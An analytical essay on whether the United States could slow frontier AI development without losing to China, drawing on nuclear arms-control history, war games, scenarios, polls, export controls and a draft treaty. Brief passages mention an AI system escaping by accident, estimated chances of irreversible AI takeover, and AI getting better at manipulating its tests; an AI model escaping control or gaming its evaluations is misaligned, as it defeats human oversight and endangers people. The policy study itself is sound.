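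Algorithmic advances are more like Teller and Ulam's 1951 idea. A few people can work one out on paper, and it may suddenly let existing equipment do much more. In 1949 the scientists believed only a full-scale test could prove a hydrogen bomb design. If new AI methods likewise need very large training runs to show their value, other countries may get some warning. But if small experiments are enough, hidden algorithmic research is closer to the Soviet biological programme, which inspectors could have missed even if the convention had provided for inspections.

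A laboratory that has destroyed its stock of a dangerous microbe can rebuild it from one hidden sample. A deleted AI model can likewise be restored from one hidden copy of its weights, which needs no special care. An insider could expose a violation, as Pasechnik did, but one who left with the weights would also be carrying the dangerous system.

Rivals can learn from a model's outputs, as they can from the fallout of a nuclear test. A laboratory could avoid this by hiding its best model, but it would lose most of the revenue from it. Prolonged cheating is therefore expensive for a private company, though much less so for a military laboratory with its own budget.

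The harm done by deception depends mostly on how long a rival can keep its work secret. The table shows what would happen to a bloc that worked at half speed because it believed its rival was doing the same, while the rival secretly worked at full speed. If both kept to half speed, the bloc's lead, measured in months of progress, would stay the same.

| Soviet activity | Time it stayed hidden | Lead that an AI bloc would lose in that time |
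|---|---|---|
| Decision to resume nuclear testing, 1961 | About 2 months | 1 month |
| Hydrogen bomb, from Truman's decision to the test of August 1953 | 3½ years | 21 months |
| Biological weapons, from the signing of the convention to Pasechnik's defection | 17½ years | Nearly 9 years |

A bloc that started eight months ahead would keep its lead in the first case but end up 13 months behind in the second. The third case is hard to imagine for AI, because a country with a lead of several years would have trouble hiding the effects on its economy and armed forces. But a much shorter violation could still do harm, since a bloc developing AI at half its rival's speed would lose an eight-month lead in 16 months.

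York's reasons for thinking that a lost lead would not matter apply only partly to AI. Existing nuclear weapons would still deter an open attack by a country with better AI, but they would do little against an AI system that escaped by accident or cyberattacks that nobody could trace. The American stock of atomic bombs also protected the country during the years that a rival needed to build hydrogen bombs in quantity. An AI developer with enough chips, by contrast, can start thousands of copies of a new model as soon as training ends.

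A secret AI model would also be more useful than a secret biological weapon. The Soviet Union's stored germs were of no use in peacetime, whereas a hidden model could write software, search for weaknesses in foreign networks and help design its successor. With recursive self-improvement, this hidden work could speed up the cheater's progress as well as put it further ahead. The Soviet Union's small gain from its biological programme is therefore poor evidence that cheating on an AI agreement would bring little.

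## Exercises, scenarios and surveys

Role-play exercises let people act out a choice about AI similar to the one Truman's advisers faced when they had to guess what the Soviet Union would do if the United States held back. In the exercises, other participants in the room play the rival.

### The Intelligence Rising games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reviewed 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the governments of the United States and China, and the other two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

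Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can describe in its own words, and divides its research effort among projects. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen, and they can keep their actions secret. The research leads through four levels to "radically transformative AI", meaning systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, the facilitator rolls dice to decide whether it is safe. Several teams often reach that point in the same turn, and one unsafe system is enough for the story to end badly.

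The companies almost always raced when their research was public. The players running them told governments how much safety mattered and then often neglected it. Governments tended to start negotiating near the end of a game, under time pressure, and usually failed to find terms that suited both sides. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system, as a hostile laggard gambles in some of the race models.

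Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply. Cheating was harder when the players had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one party with a large research capacity cheated anyway.

No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. If the games were independent samples, this result would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. Real laboratories have shown more caution, at least with less powerful systems. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, and Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model. But both companies expected to have another model to sell within months, whereas a team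 on the last turn of a game has no later turn in which to benefit from its caution.

### How players and rules shaped the games

Some of these patterns were built into the rules. The designers made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that governments usually acted too late. The facilitators also found that China nationalised its companies more easily than the United States did, but they made American teams pass extra tests, representing opposition in Congress or the courts, to nationalise a company. That result mostly reflects what the designers already believed about the two countries.

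The choice of players also matters. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Of the 35 games played in person, 21 were in Britain, seven were in the United States and none were in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that the Chinese team was typically more responsible and predictable than the American one. This may reflect how people in Britain and America imagine Chinese leaders more than how those leaders behave. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other.

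The evidence also depends heavily on memory, because the facilitators filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. The three who ran the games had also designed the exercise and helped write the study. In 2023 they added a "policy tree" based on new research into rules for frontier AI, but the study leaves out the games that used it. Those games might have shown whether players slow down more readily when they are given a workable policy.

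Exercises like this are better for finding moves that planners have overlooked than for estimating how likely those moves are. Theft of a rival's model or research secrets was one of the most common events across all the games, and a theft on the final turn could turn a comfortable lead into a close race. A bloc that plans to slow down because it has a lead should take the risk of theft seriously, whatever its exact probability. Running the games also made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states.

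### What a controlled experiment would add

The games can't show whether facing a rival not bound by safety rules makes people less careful, because nobody varied that condition while keeping the rest of the game the same. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning similar teams to a version in which safety rules bind everyone or one in which they bind only one side. If 60% of teams chose caution in the first version and 40% in the second, researchers would need about 97 teams in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 43 games split about evenly between the versions, and one decision counted per game, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more.

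Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on linking trade to cooperation showed how much a single rule can matter. But their game had no race and no accidents, so it doesn't show how much safety people would give up to stay ahead. AI models could play a race game thousands of times at little cost, though the results would be much weaker evidence about ministers or executives than about the models themselves.

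### An American slowdown without China

In written scenarios, an author rather than a group of players decides what each side does next. The best-known recent example is *AI 2040* by AI Futures Project, the group that earlier wrote *AI 2027*. In its recommended course, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and delay superintelligence to 2040. AI Futures Project said in its announcement that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. In the alternative Plan B, the United States sabotages China's programme and uses the resulting lead to work on safety, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026).

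Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A avoids the hardest part of the bargaining. The plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

Soon after the employees' statement on pacing, the same group, AI Futures Project, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a version that reverses the order. In it, the federal government first makes American companies slow down, and an agreement with China may follow later or never. China doesn't have to agree to anything at the start, so Friedman's problem arises only once the United States asks it to join. The plan still depends on a chain of assumptions.

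| Step | What has to be true | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The government acts in time | It recognises when AI can fully automate software engineering, and slows development from about then | The slowdown starts after more dangerous systems exist |
| Companies obey | Auditors working inside them can check how they use their computing power | Research continues under another name |
| China depends on American progress | It would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, although it is only four to eight months behind | China catches up in less than a year |
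| The United States can respond | It notices that China is about to take the lead, and speeds up again | The lead disappears before anyone acts |
| The extra time reduces the danger | Researchers and companies use it to make AI safer and to protect models from theft | The same danger arrives about a year later |

If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. Some failures would do less harm than others, however. A slowdown that started late might still help, while one that let China take the lead unnoticed could leave the United States worse off than if it had never slowed down.

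The second and third steps determine how long the slowdown can last. One proposed rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to discourage companies from passing off ordinary research as safety research, since competitors could use the results. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as an extra 5% of computing power spent on them directly. By the square-root rule, a company that previously spent 64% on capabilities, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would then improve its models at about 40% of its former speed.

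If Chinese laboratories would take a year to close a six-month lead after American companies stopped, they would be moving at half their present speed. The calculation above of how much outsiders gain by following happens to assume the same share. If the other half of their speed shrinks in proportion to American progress, slowing that progress to 40% of its present speed would mean they took about 20 months to catch up. The total delay to American development would be 12 months in either case. These estimates assume that the square-root rule still holds once AI does most of the programming, which nobody has tested.

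The fifth step is the least certain. The group also illustrates a different rule, a limit on risk. It supposes that going from automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group converts this into a risk limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies.

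That limit looks too loose for a slowdown. If the companies' risks are independent, a 1% monthly risk at each company adds up to a total of 40% after about 17 months. A year's delay would extend the original 18 months to 30, raising the total to about 60%. Each company would have to stay below 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. Extra time therefore helps only if the companies use it to cut the monthly risk enough to lower the total.

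AI Futures Project also suggests relaxing the risk limit if China speeds up and tightening it if China adopts similar rules. Under this rule, faster Chinese development would raise the risk that Americans accept from their own companies, just as Japan's refusal to cooperate led to bigger American battleships.

The group doesn't expect whoever wins the race to slow down voluntarily, so it thinks the government has to compel the slowdown. Its members disagree about when compulsion should begin, partly because their median forecasts for automated programming range from 2027 to 2030. Some think aggressive pacing would clearly be good already, while others consider it neutral or only slightly good. They all support a moderate trial now so that regulators can learn how to pace development. One reader of the AI 2040 announcement doubted that a government which took superintelligence seriously would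 leave it in private hands. A government takeover would change the second step completely, because officials would be checking their own laboratories.

In *Plan A*, a post about further work on the scenario, Larsen (2026) argues that people with rival proposals should write them out in similar detail, because a plan that nobody has worked through is more likely to contain an unnoticed contradiction. The risk limit above supports this point, since the problem appears only when someone adds up the months. But a single story can make one future seem more likely than it is. CFG's *The future of AI* instead uses five contrasting scenarios, from a slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that governments can look for policies that work in several of them. A slowdown that depends on a year's lead may be convincing in one story, but it would do badly in any future where the lead is short.

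### Public opinion about the pace

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September. Asked about the development of AI technology in the United States, 64% answered "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow". The margin of error for the whole sample is 2.9 percentage points.

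The question about pace did not mention rivals. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want every country to slow down but still oppose an American slowdown that China ignores. Other answers in the poll give a hint of how respondents might weigh these concerns. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

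If "slightly fewer" means 45%, these figures are consistent with anywhere from 19% to 55% of adults thinking both that AI is moving too fast and that competing with China is not a high priority. That group is not the same as the supporters of a one-sided slowdown. Some of its members might oppose one if they expected China to take the lead, while some people who care about competing with China might support one because they think the American lead is large enough to give up part of it.

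A poll could measure the difference directly by splitting its sample at random. It would ask one half whether the United States should slow its most advanced AI if China did the same, and the other half whether it should do so if China did not. The gap between the two answers would show how much support depends on what China does. The poll still wouldn't show how voters would react months later, after a Chinese model had taken first place.

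The employees' statement on pacing does mention rivals, but employees chose whether to sign it, so the number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agreed. An employee could also support the international effort the signatories asked for while opposing any slowdown that bound only American companies.

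## Proposals for dealing with countries outside the agreement

Support for an American slowdown probably depends on what China would do, so several proposals aim to slow China down too or persuade it to join. Governments could keep chips from outsiders, reward them for restraint, threaten them, or damage their data centres. They have used versions of all these methods to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and other military technology, with mixed results.

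### Withholding chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. The Wire China (2025) describes how officials kept adding rules until January 2025, and how the second Trump administration then used the controls as leverage in trade talks. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the number of chips matters far more than the chip model, because training, research and serving customers all require many chips.

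In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. A new rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*). The rule also closes the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. A week later the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying such computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had earlier paused that investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agency in charge.

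Rhodium Group estimates how far American computing power would exceed China's in 2030 under looser and stricter controls. In the looser case, Chinese companies can rent American computing power through large American cloud providers. In the stricter case, Washington stops smuggling, H200 sales and unregulated rental. The last column below converts these national ratios into the share of its computing power that a leading American laboratory would need to match its Chinese rival's research speed. It assumes that the laboratory's advantage rises and falls with the national ratio. Parrack put that advantage at 3.5 to one when the national ratio was nine to one.

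| Controls | China's own chip production | US computing power relative to China's in 2030 | Share a leading US laboratory would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Grows fast | 3 times | 86% |
| Looser | Grows slowly | 5 times | 51% |
| Stricter | Grows fast | 5 times | 51% |
| Stricter | Grows slowly | 17 times | 15% |

Strict controls could therefore mean that the United States gives up much less by slowing down. But if the controls caused Chinese chip production to grow fast, the United States would have five times China's computing power, the same as under looser controls and slow growth in Chinese production. The case for strict controls depends on how much they speed up China's own chipmaking.

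Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls make China try harder to produce its own chips, because they deepen the shortages that drive its effort. This is probably partly right, but Beijing also seems to want its own chips even when American ones are for sale. In May 2026, Chinese companies had still not completed their approved H200 purchases, on guidance from Beijing, according to a Reuters report quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. American rules on how buyers could use the chips also hindered the purchases. Loosening the controls would not necessarily end China's drive for self-reliance.

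That drive has not yet produced many chips by American standards, and Huawei's output will probably fall further behind Nvidia's in 2027. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) finds that China's new machines for printing advanced circuits are not ready for production, although servicing by American and allied companies is helping China develop them. So far the controls have probably denied China more computing power than they have led it to build.

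The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a chip export threshold that would move with China's progress, so that China could buy chips only slightly better than those it makes itself. This would take customers from Chinese chipmakers without giving China the best American products. The policy would still need to limit how many chips China could buy, since enough slightly better chips can train a frontier model.

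### What earlier embargoes achieved

The closest precedent for the chip controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used it to agree on a list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc or China. CoCom had no founding treaty, and each member enforced the list under its own laws.

Soviet computing fell years behind American computing. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc's copies reached production in about 1972, when IBM had begun to replace the originals. It's hard to say how much of this delay CoCom's export controls caused, because central planning also held back Soviet industry. Copying saved design work, but it committed Soviet engineers to following IBM.

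Evasion of the West's Cold War export controls was common, and a single sale could matter a great deal. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold a Soviet shipyard the equipment to make quieter submarine propellers. Members also disagreed about how strict to be. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions on trade with China, and other members followed. Chip controls also depend on allies, especially the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the chipmaking equipment. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) argues that the present rules let key technology reach China while also reducing American companies' incentive to invest.

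Nuclear exporters began coordinating more closely after India exploded a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Their rules required buyers to accept inspections and promise not to use the equipment for explosives. Pakistan got around these rules by using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s and by buying parts from European companies a few at a time. It could probably build a bomb by the late 1980s, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Supplier controls made bombs slower and more expensive to build, but they didn't stop a determined government with stolen designs.

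The Khan case is also a reason to protect laboratories. The Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and test those guidelines in a government facility. Better security reduces the harm a slowdown would do to the bloc, because it makes it harder for rivals to catch up by stealing the bloc's models. Outsiders also have less reason to object to it than to an embargo.

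Chip denial, by contrast, gives outsiders a reason to race and no reason to join the agreement, since a country under embargo gains nothing by holding back. It may also be less urgent than its supporters think. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect a slower United States to lose to China misjudge what China can do. The title refers to a Soviet lead in missiles that American politicians feared in the late 1950s but that did not exist.

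### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Rewards give outsiders a reason to join. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, offered other countries access to civilian nuclear technology, and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament, if they gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The NPT has 191 parties, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that borrows from it.

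Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

Kennedy's forecast was far too high, but the treaty may not be the main reason. The forecast drew on estimates of which countries could build a bomb, and many of those countries had little desire to. Others, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. When South Korea and Taiwan began weapons work in the 1970s, the United States pressed them to stop, and both depended on it for their defence. Building a bomb was also difficult and expensive.

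The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably discouraged some countries from seeking nuclear weapons. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that members were less likely to seek them, even after accounting for the fact that countries with little interest in them were more likely to join. Civilian nuclear technology, however, looks like a poor reward for joining. Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, since the same training and equipment served both purposes. This problem is more severe with AI, because the chips that run a hospital's software can also train a dangerous model.

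### What a bloc could offer

Chips and protection could still attract countries that have no frontier laboratories of their own. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers with different access to American AI chips. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers, treating partners such as India and Poland more generously, and using chips as leverage in negotiations. The United States could make access depend on safety rules as well as on precautions against smuggling. A bloc would lose little of its lead this way, provided the chips stayed where it could monitor them.

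China is a much harder case. A discussion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* raised the NPT as a possible model for AI talks within two or three years. But the NPT let five countries keep their weapons while everyone else went without, and China joined only in 1992, 28 years after its first nuclear test, as one of the five. A country only months behind the frontier has little reason to accept the terms the NPT gave Sweden or Japan. In Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing, a laggard close behind the leader also refuses to stop.

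Selling China more chips without conditions would reduce the American advantage in computing power. Renting would be safer than selling, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer but can't recall a chip. In Rhodium Group's looser scenario, which relies on renting, the advantage still shrinks from a peak of seven times in 2027 to five or three times by 2030. Offering China computing power therefore makes a slowdown riskier unless China slows down in return.

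### A threat to throttle China's supply

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If both countries slowed down equally from where they stand now, the American lead would last as long as the deal did. They therefore propose that the United States offer a mutual deal and be ready to throttle China's AI supply if China refuses.

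The threat to throttle supplies is meant to make racing less attractive than the deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China values a race with its present supplies at 5, a race with throttled supplies at 2, a fair mutual deal at 4 and permanent second place at 1. Without a threat, it would race. If it were certain that refusing would lead to throttling, it would take the fair deal but still reject permanent second place. If it were unsure, it would take the fair deal only if it put the chance of throttling above one in three.

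China's own chip production would weaken the threat. If throttling reduced the value of racing only to 3.5, China would prefer the deal only if it thought the chance of throttling was above two in three. The threat is therefore likely to work best soon, while Chinese chipmakers supply only a small part of the chips the country needs.

NATO similarly combined a threat with an offer in 1979. It announced that it would place 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and offered to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union first. The Soviet government walked out of the talks when the missiles began to arrive, and signed the INF Treaty only in December 1987, eight years after the announcement and under a new leader. Both sides gave up all their missiles of this kind, which supports Goldstein and Salib's view that a strong rival wants equal terms. Japan's acceptance of a smaller navy in 1922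 is evidence against that view, although Japan gave notice 12 years later that it would leave the naval treaty.

Washington may find it hard to make the threat credible. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that China's restrictions on rare earths, metals that many industries need, frightened the administration into a less aggressive technology policy. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep the United States from committing fully to either strict or loose controls. Washington also gave up leverage by approving H200 sales without asking for any limits on AI in return.

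A public threat could also backfire, since Chinese state media had already dismissed Amodei's essay on pacing as a "Cold War script". Zhuang (2026) finds in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Chinese technology and policy experts are more often sceptical than opposed, and that some influential ones have privately shown interest in pacing. Those experts would find it harder to argue for a slowdown at home if it looked like surrender to an American ultimatum.

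If China took the deal, both sides would slow down and the United States would lose little or none of its lead. If China refused and the United States carried out the threat, the strict export controls described above would take effect, increasing the American advantage but making China more determined to produce its own chips. Washington would do worst if it made the threat and then backed down, because that would encourage China to stockpile chips and leave it no reason to sign.

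Goldstein and Salib (2025) earlier proposed, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Neither country would be in second place, since both would own the leading project. But each government would have to share its most valuable technology with its main rival.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself or getting better at manipulating its tests. Both countries would slow or pause specified work if the signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. This may be easier to sign than a permanent cap on the speed of development, because neither country would have to give up anything now. But recursive self-improvement could leave very little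 time between the warning and the danger.

### Limits that the United States and China would enforce on everyone

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their draft in November 2025. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely, which they think may take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, someone else might catch up in a couple of years, so the draft applies its limits to the whole world.

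| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence | Prohibited |
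| Running existing models | Allowed |

The draft caps training at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft would have banned it.

The limit on cluster size supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100 chips working at half their top speed would need about four years to carry out 10^24 operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability threefold every year. After three years at that rate, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in under two months. The draft therefore also bans some research, and this ban is its most controversial part.

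Countries that refuse to sign would get no AI chips and no equipment for making them. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate without supervision the hardware that could lead to superintelligence. Members would also help, or at least not obstruct, one another's efforts to prevent work on superintelligence elsewhere. They would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could go on to disrupt a project directly. The draft is stricter than the NPT, which only forbids members to help others get the bomb. Scher and colleagues think one project anywhere could kill everyone, so they can't accept even a few holdouts like India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT.

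The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. Ten years later the Soviet Union told the United States that it had found a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert, and pressure from several governments made South Africa abandon the test. But South Africa later built six bombs in secret. China and Russia also voted for UN sanctions on North Korea from 2006, which did not stop its nuclear programme, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions. Joint enforcement can stop a visible step such as a nuclear test, but it may fail once the enforcing countries stop cooperating.

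With AI, joint enforcement would have a large advantage because it would include China, the country most likely to supply outsiders with chips that the United States denies them. A country that stayed outside would have almost nowhere to buy AI hardware, so most would probably sign. Members would lose little ground to one another, because all of them would stop. Getting China and the United States to agree to the draft would be difficult. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead and that neither government is worried enough to sign it.

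The draft may also be going out of date. *The Closing Window* (2026), which describes a similar system, points out that people can be left free to run existing models only while those models are not catastrophically dangerous. Once they are, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use AI, including on small clusters. That may be soon, since OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for hacking in September 2026.

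### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge what people do with them. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so an agreement could track new ones from the factory. Existing chips are harder to find, so Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections.

Checking whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one currently appears to require physical access, because remote methods are at an early stage. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government and industry build hardware testbeds and one fully verifiable data centre. A government that expected to need an agreement relying on such checks would have to start this work years before signing.

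Research is the hardest thing to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could interview many of them and notice if a large group disappeared from public work. But a small team looking for a better algorithm on ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

One weakness of the draft is that either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Members can demand up to 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours, but each inspection needs the consent of the executive council. The council decides by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. In practice, each would depend on its own spies and satellites.

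The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that arms control's method of counting and capping does not fit AI, which is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapons. It describes AI rivalry as a competition over inputs such as computing power, factories and talent. This is a good objection to a treaty that tried to count capabilities, but a weaker one to limits on computing power, because inspectors can count chips. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also maintain that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

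Verification gets harder the longer a pause lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause when one is six months ahead of the other. Both keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed research would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. Two years later, it would need less than six months. The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so both countries must spend more on monitoring. Eventually monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them.

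| Terms of the pause in Gan's example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never becomes worthwhile |

These estimates in months depend on assumed values and are not a forecast. Still, Plan A, the scenario by AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause, more than three times as long as the basic case allows. A limit on new chips would help, since growth in computing power shortens the time to respond.

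The results of Gan's model also conflict with Goldstein and Salib's advice. The agreement works only if the follower is at least 6.89 months from catching up, but a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, even from six months behind. Equal terms may be necessary to get China to sign, but they would therefore make its compliance much more expensive to check. Export controls give the leader more time to respond but make the deal less attractive to China.

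### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that can't get an agreement might try to stop a rival by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. If one country rushed to gain AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and might eventually bomb data centres. Expecting this, no country would try. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already in roughly this situation, and that governments should make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

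If the threat worked, a bloc could slow down without fearing that an outsider would use the time to take a decisive lead. The threat would apply to the bloc too, so an outsider would have less reason to fear that the United States would rush to take one.

Critics, including researchers at RAND and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in a 2025 essay, doubt that threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects would work nearly as well as nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually, and no obvious line separates ordinary progress from an attempt to gain dominance. The decisive step might be an algorithm that no spy notices. A government could also mistake a routine training run for such an attempt and start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that the threat is imperfect but argue that a country doesn't need certainty to be deterred.

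Sabotage also tends to delay a project without ending it. A laboratory can restore a model from a backup and move its work to another site. If each cyberattack set the leader back a month, a rival eight months behind would need eight successful attacks to catch up, and the leader would improve its defences after each one. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have created, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months.

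Bombing has had more varied results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and better hidden programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. Iraq had the money and staff to start again in secret, and a major AI power would have far more of both.

An outsider threatened with sabotage may hide and harden its data centres before it slows down. Hidden data centres would make a later agreement harder to verify. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that fear of sabotage will push rivals towards inspections, since a country that can prove it isn't trying to gain a decisive lead in AI has less reason to expect an attack. Rivals seem more likely to accept inspections if they already have an agreement to join, with limits that also bind the country making the threat.
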